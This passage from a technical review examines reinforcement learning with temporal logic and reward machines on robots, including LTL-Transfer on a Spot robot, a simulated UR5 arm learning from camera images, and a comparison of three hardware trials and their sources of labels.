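In *LTL-Transfer* (2022), the learned policy made only the high-level decisions. *LTL-Transfer* trains policies on a few formulas and splits them into skills. It stores each skill with two conditions, one that stays true while the skill runs and one that the skill brings about. For a new formula, a program looks for a chain of skills whose conditions fit the transitions of the formula's automaton.

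The robot was a Spot, a four-legged machine with an arm, in a laboratory arranged like a household and divided into 25 cells. It learned two tasks in simulation: reach the book before going to desk A, and reach the juice before going to desk B. The test had ten new formulas. Eight asked for two deliveries in a fixed order, for example

$$\mathsf{F}(\text{book} \wedge \mathsf{F}(\text{desk}_A \wedge \mathsf{F}(\text{juice} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{desk}_B))).$$

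The robot could build these from the four skills it had learned. The other two formulas added prohibitions, such as not going to the juice before reaching desk A. Neither training task had taught the robot to keep away from the juice, so the program could not guarantee that the skill for reaching the book would avoid it. The program was meant to abort rather than risk a violation.

The paper reports that the robot behaved as expected on both kinds of formula, but not how many times it tried each one. All the comparisons with other methods took place in a 19 by 19 gridworld. After training on 50 formulas there, the method solved more than 90% of 500 new ones and never broke a constraint. It was compared with two other methods that use temporal logic and an agent that moved at random, but not with any method that learned without logic.

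On the physical robot, the reinforcement learning policy chose which neighbouring cell to enter next. Spot's built-in motion planners moved its body and arm, and an object detector that the researchers had adapted to the scene found the grasp point in a camera image. Because the map was known and had only 25 cells, an ordinary shortest-path search could also have chosen the cells. The demonstration therefore shows that the method can work on top of a robot's existing software, but gives little evidence about learning to control a robot.

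The detector did not supply the labels. "Book" becomes true when the robot enters the cell that contains the book, before it tries to pick the book up. If the grasp failed, the automaton would already have moved on, so the robot could go to the desk with an empty gripper and still satisfy the formula.

The robot trial of Lang2LTL, by Liu and colleagues, is even further from reinforcement learning. A mobile robot followed 52 navigation commands in two indoor environments. Lang2LTL only translates commands into formulas, so a separate planner found the routes. The trial tested whether the robot received correctly translated instructions, and it offers no evidence about sparse rewards or exploration.

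### An arm that learns from camera images

*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2021) addressed a harder sensing problem, but only in simulation. A UR5, a common industrial arm, learned to stack two blocks or sort three into their places using images from a fixed camera above a table. For each pixel, a neural network estimated the values of picking something up and putting something down there. The propositions stated where each block was, for instance in the gripper or on the table.

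Stacking two red blocks was surprisingly difficult without the automaton state. If the image shows two blocks on the table, the arm should pick one up. If it shows only one, the arm is holding the other and should put it down. The accompanying table gives the estimated values of the best pick-up action and the best put-down action when both blocks are on the table.

| | Best pick | Best place |
|---|---|---|
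| Correct values | 0 | −0.147 |
| With the automaton state | −0.021 | −0.152 |
| Without it | −0.073 | −0.090 |

Both agents received the same intermediate rewards from the reward machine. The agent without the automaton state could barely tell the two kinds of action apart, although the image contained the information needed to do so. The difference between the agents disappeared in another version, where the simulator changed the blocks' colour whenever the gripper held one. So the agent mainly needed a clear signal that it was holding a block. On a real arm, a simple sensor in the gripper could provide that signal.

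In the sorting task, the agent with the automaton state learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 for the agent that had only the intermediate rewards. In the stacking experiments, 800 training steps took 32,000 actions. At that rate, 2,000 steps would take 80,000 actions, and a physical arm that took five seconds per action would need more than four and a half days of continuous work.

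The simulator's hard-coded detectors supplied the labels. Camacho and colleagues suggest that a real robot could use a depth camera, simple force sensors and hand-written rules, or neural networks trained to recognise the objects. They tested none of these, and DeFazio and colleagues later noted that the method had not been tried on a physical robot.

### The labels that worked on hardware

Perhaps hardware trials succeed when the propositions are few and easy to sense. The table compares the three trials in which a robot carried out a policy learned through reinforcement learning.

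| | Baxter arm | Unitree A1 | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Li and colleagues | DeFazio and colleagues | *LTL-Transfer* |
| Learning | on the robot | in simulation | in simulation, with a planner for the movements |
| Propositions | three regions, gripper open, gripper closed | contact of each foot | cells of the book, the juice and two desks |
| Source of the labels | joint encoders and motion-tracking cameras | force sensors in the feet | the robot's position on a 25-cell map |
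| Reported result | 10 successes in 10 attempts | all six gaits worked, no count | as expected, no count |
| Comparison without logic on the robot | a hand-written reward, which failed | none | none |

All three demonstrations fit the hypothesis. Each used four or five propositions about position, contact or the opening of a gripper. But they can't confirm it, because no team tried a long list of propositions or ones that are hard to sense. Researchers choose propositions they expect to work, and they seldom publish a demonstration that failed. We would see the same three successes if harder propositions could also work but nobody had tried them yet.

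The equipment needed for sensing also varies more than the short descriptions suggest. Motion tracking requires cameras around the room and gives the gripper's position almost as a simulator would. Baxter could have calculated that position from its joint angles, though less accurately. The A1's force sensors are built into the robot, which helps explain why it could leave the laboratory.

Every proposition in these demonstrations describes the robot's own body: where its gripper is, which cell it stands in, or which feet touch the ground. None describes a change in another object, such as bread landing in the slot or a book leaving the shelf. The toaster, the desks and the shelf were at known positions, so the robot's position was enough to decide the label. The method of Pannacci and colleagues, which learned its labels from images, was also limited to places.

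Robots can also avoid some labelling if the labels are used only during training in the simulator. The A1 needs labels while it walks because its policy takes the state of the reward machine as an input. Atasever and colleagues use their formulas only to calculate rewards during training. Their policy's inputs are the commanded speed, the gait for that speed, its previous action and 15 steps of readings from the robot's own sensors, so it would need no labels on a physical Barkour. This works for a gait because the last third of a second contains most of the information the robot needs. A robot that has to remember fetching coffee ten minutes ago needs either an automaton with labels or some other record of what it has done.

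None of the three hardware papers reports how often its labels were wrong, so we can't tell from them whether the error rates that caused trouble in the noisy gridworlds are typical of real sensors. They do show that the methods can run on a robot with real delays and imperfect movements, which a simulator can't establish.

Researchers have rarely tested whether the logic helps on a physical robot. *An Investigation of Reward Machines for Robotics*, a project brief from January 2026, still asks how useful reward machines are in typical robotics applications. It proposes comparing a reward machine with an ordinary reward on an inspection or manufacturing task in simulation.
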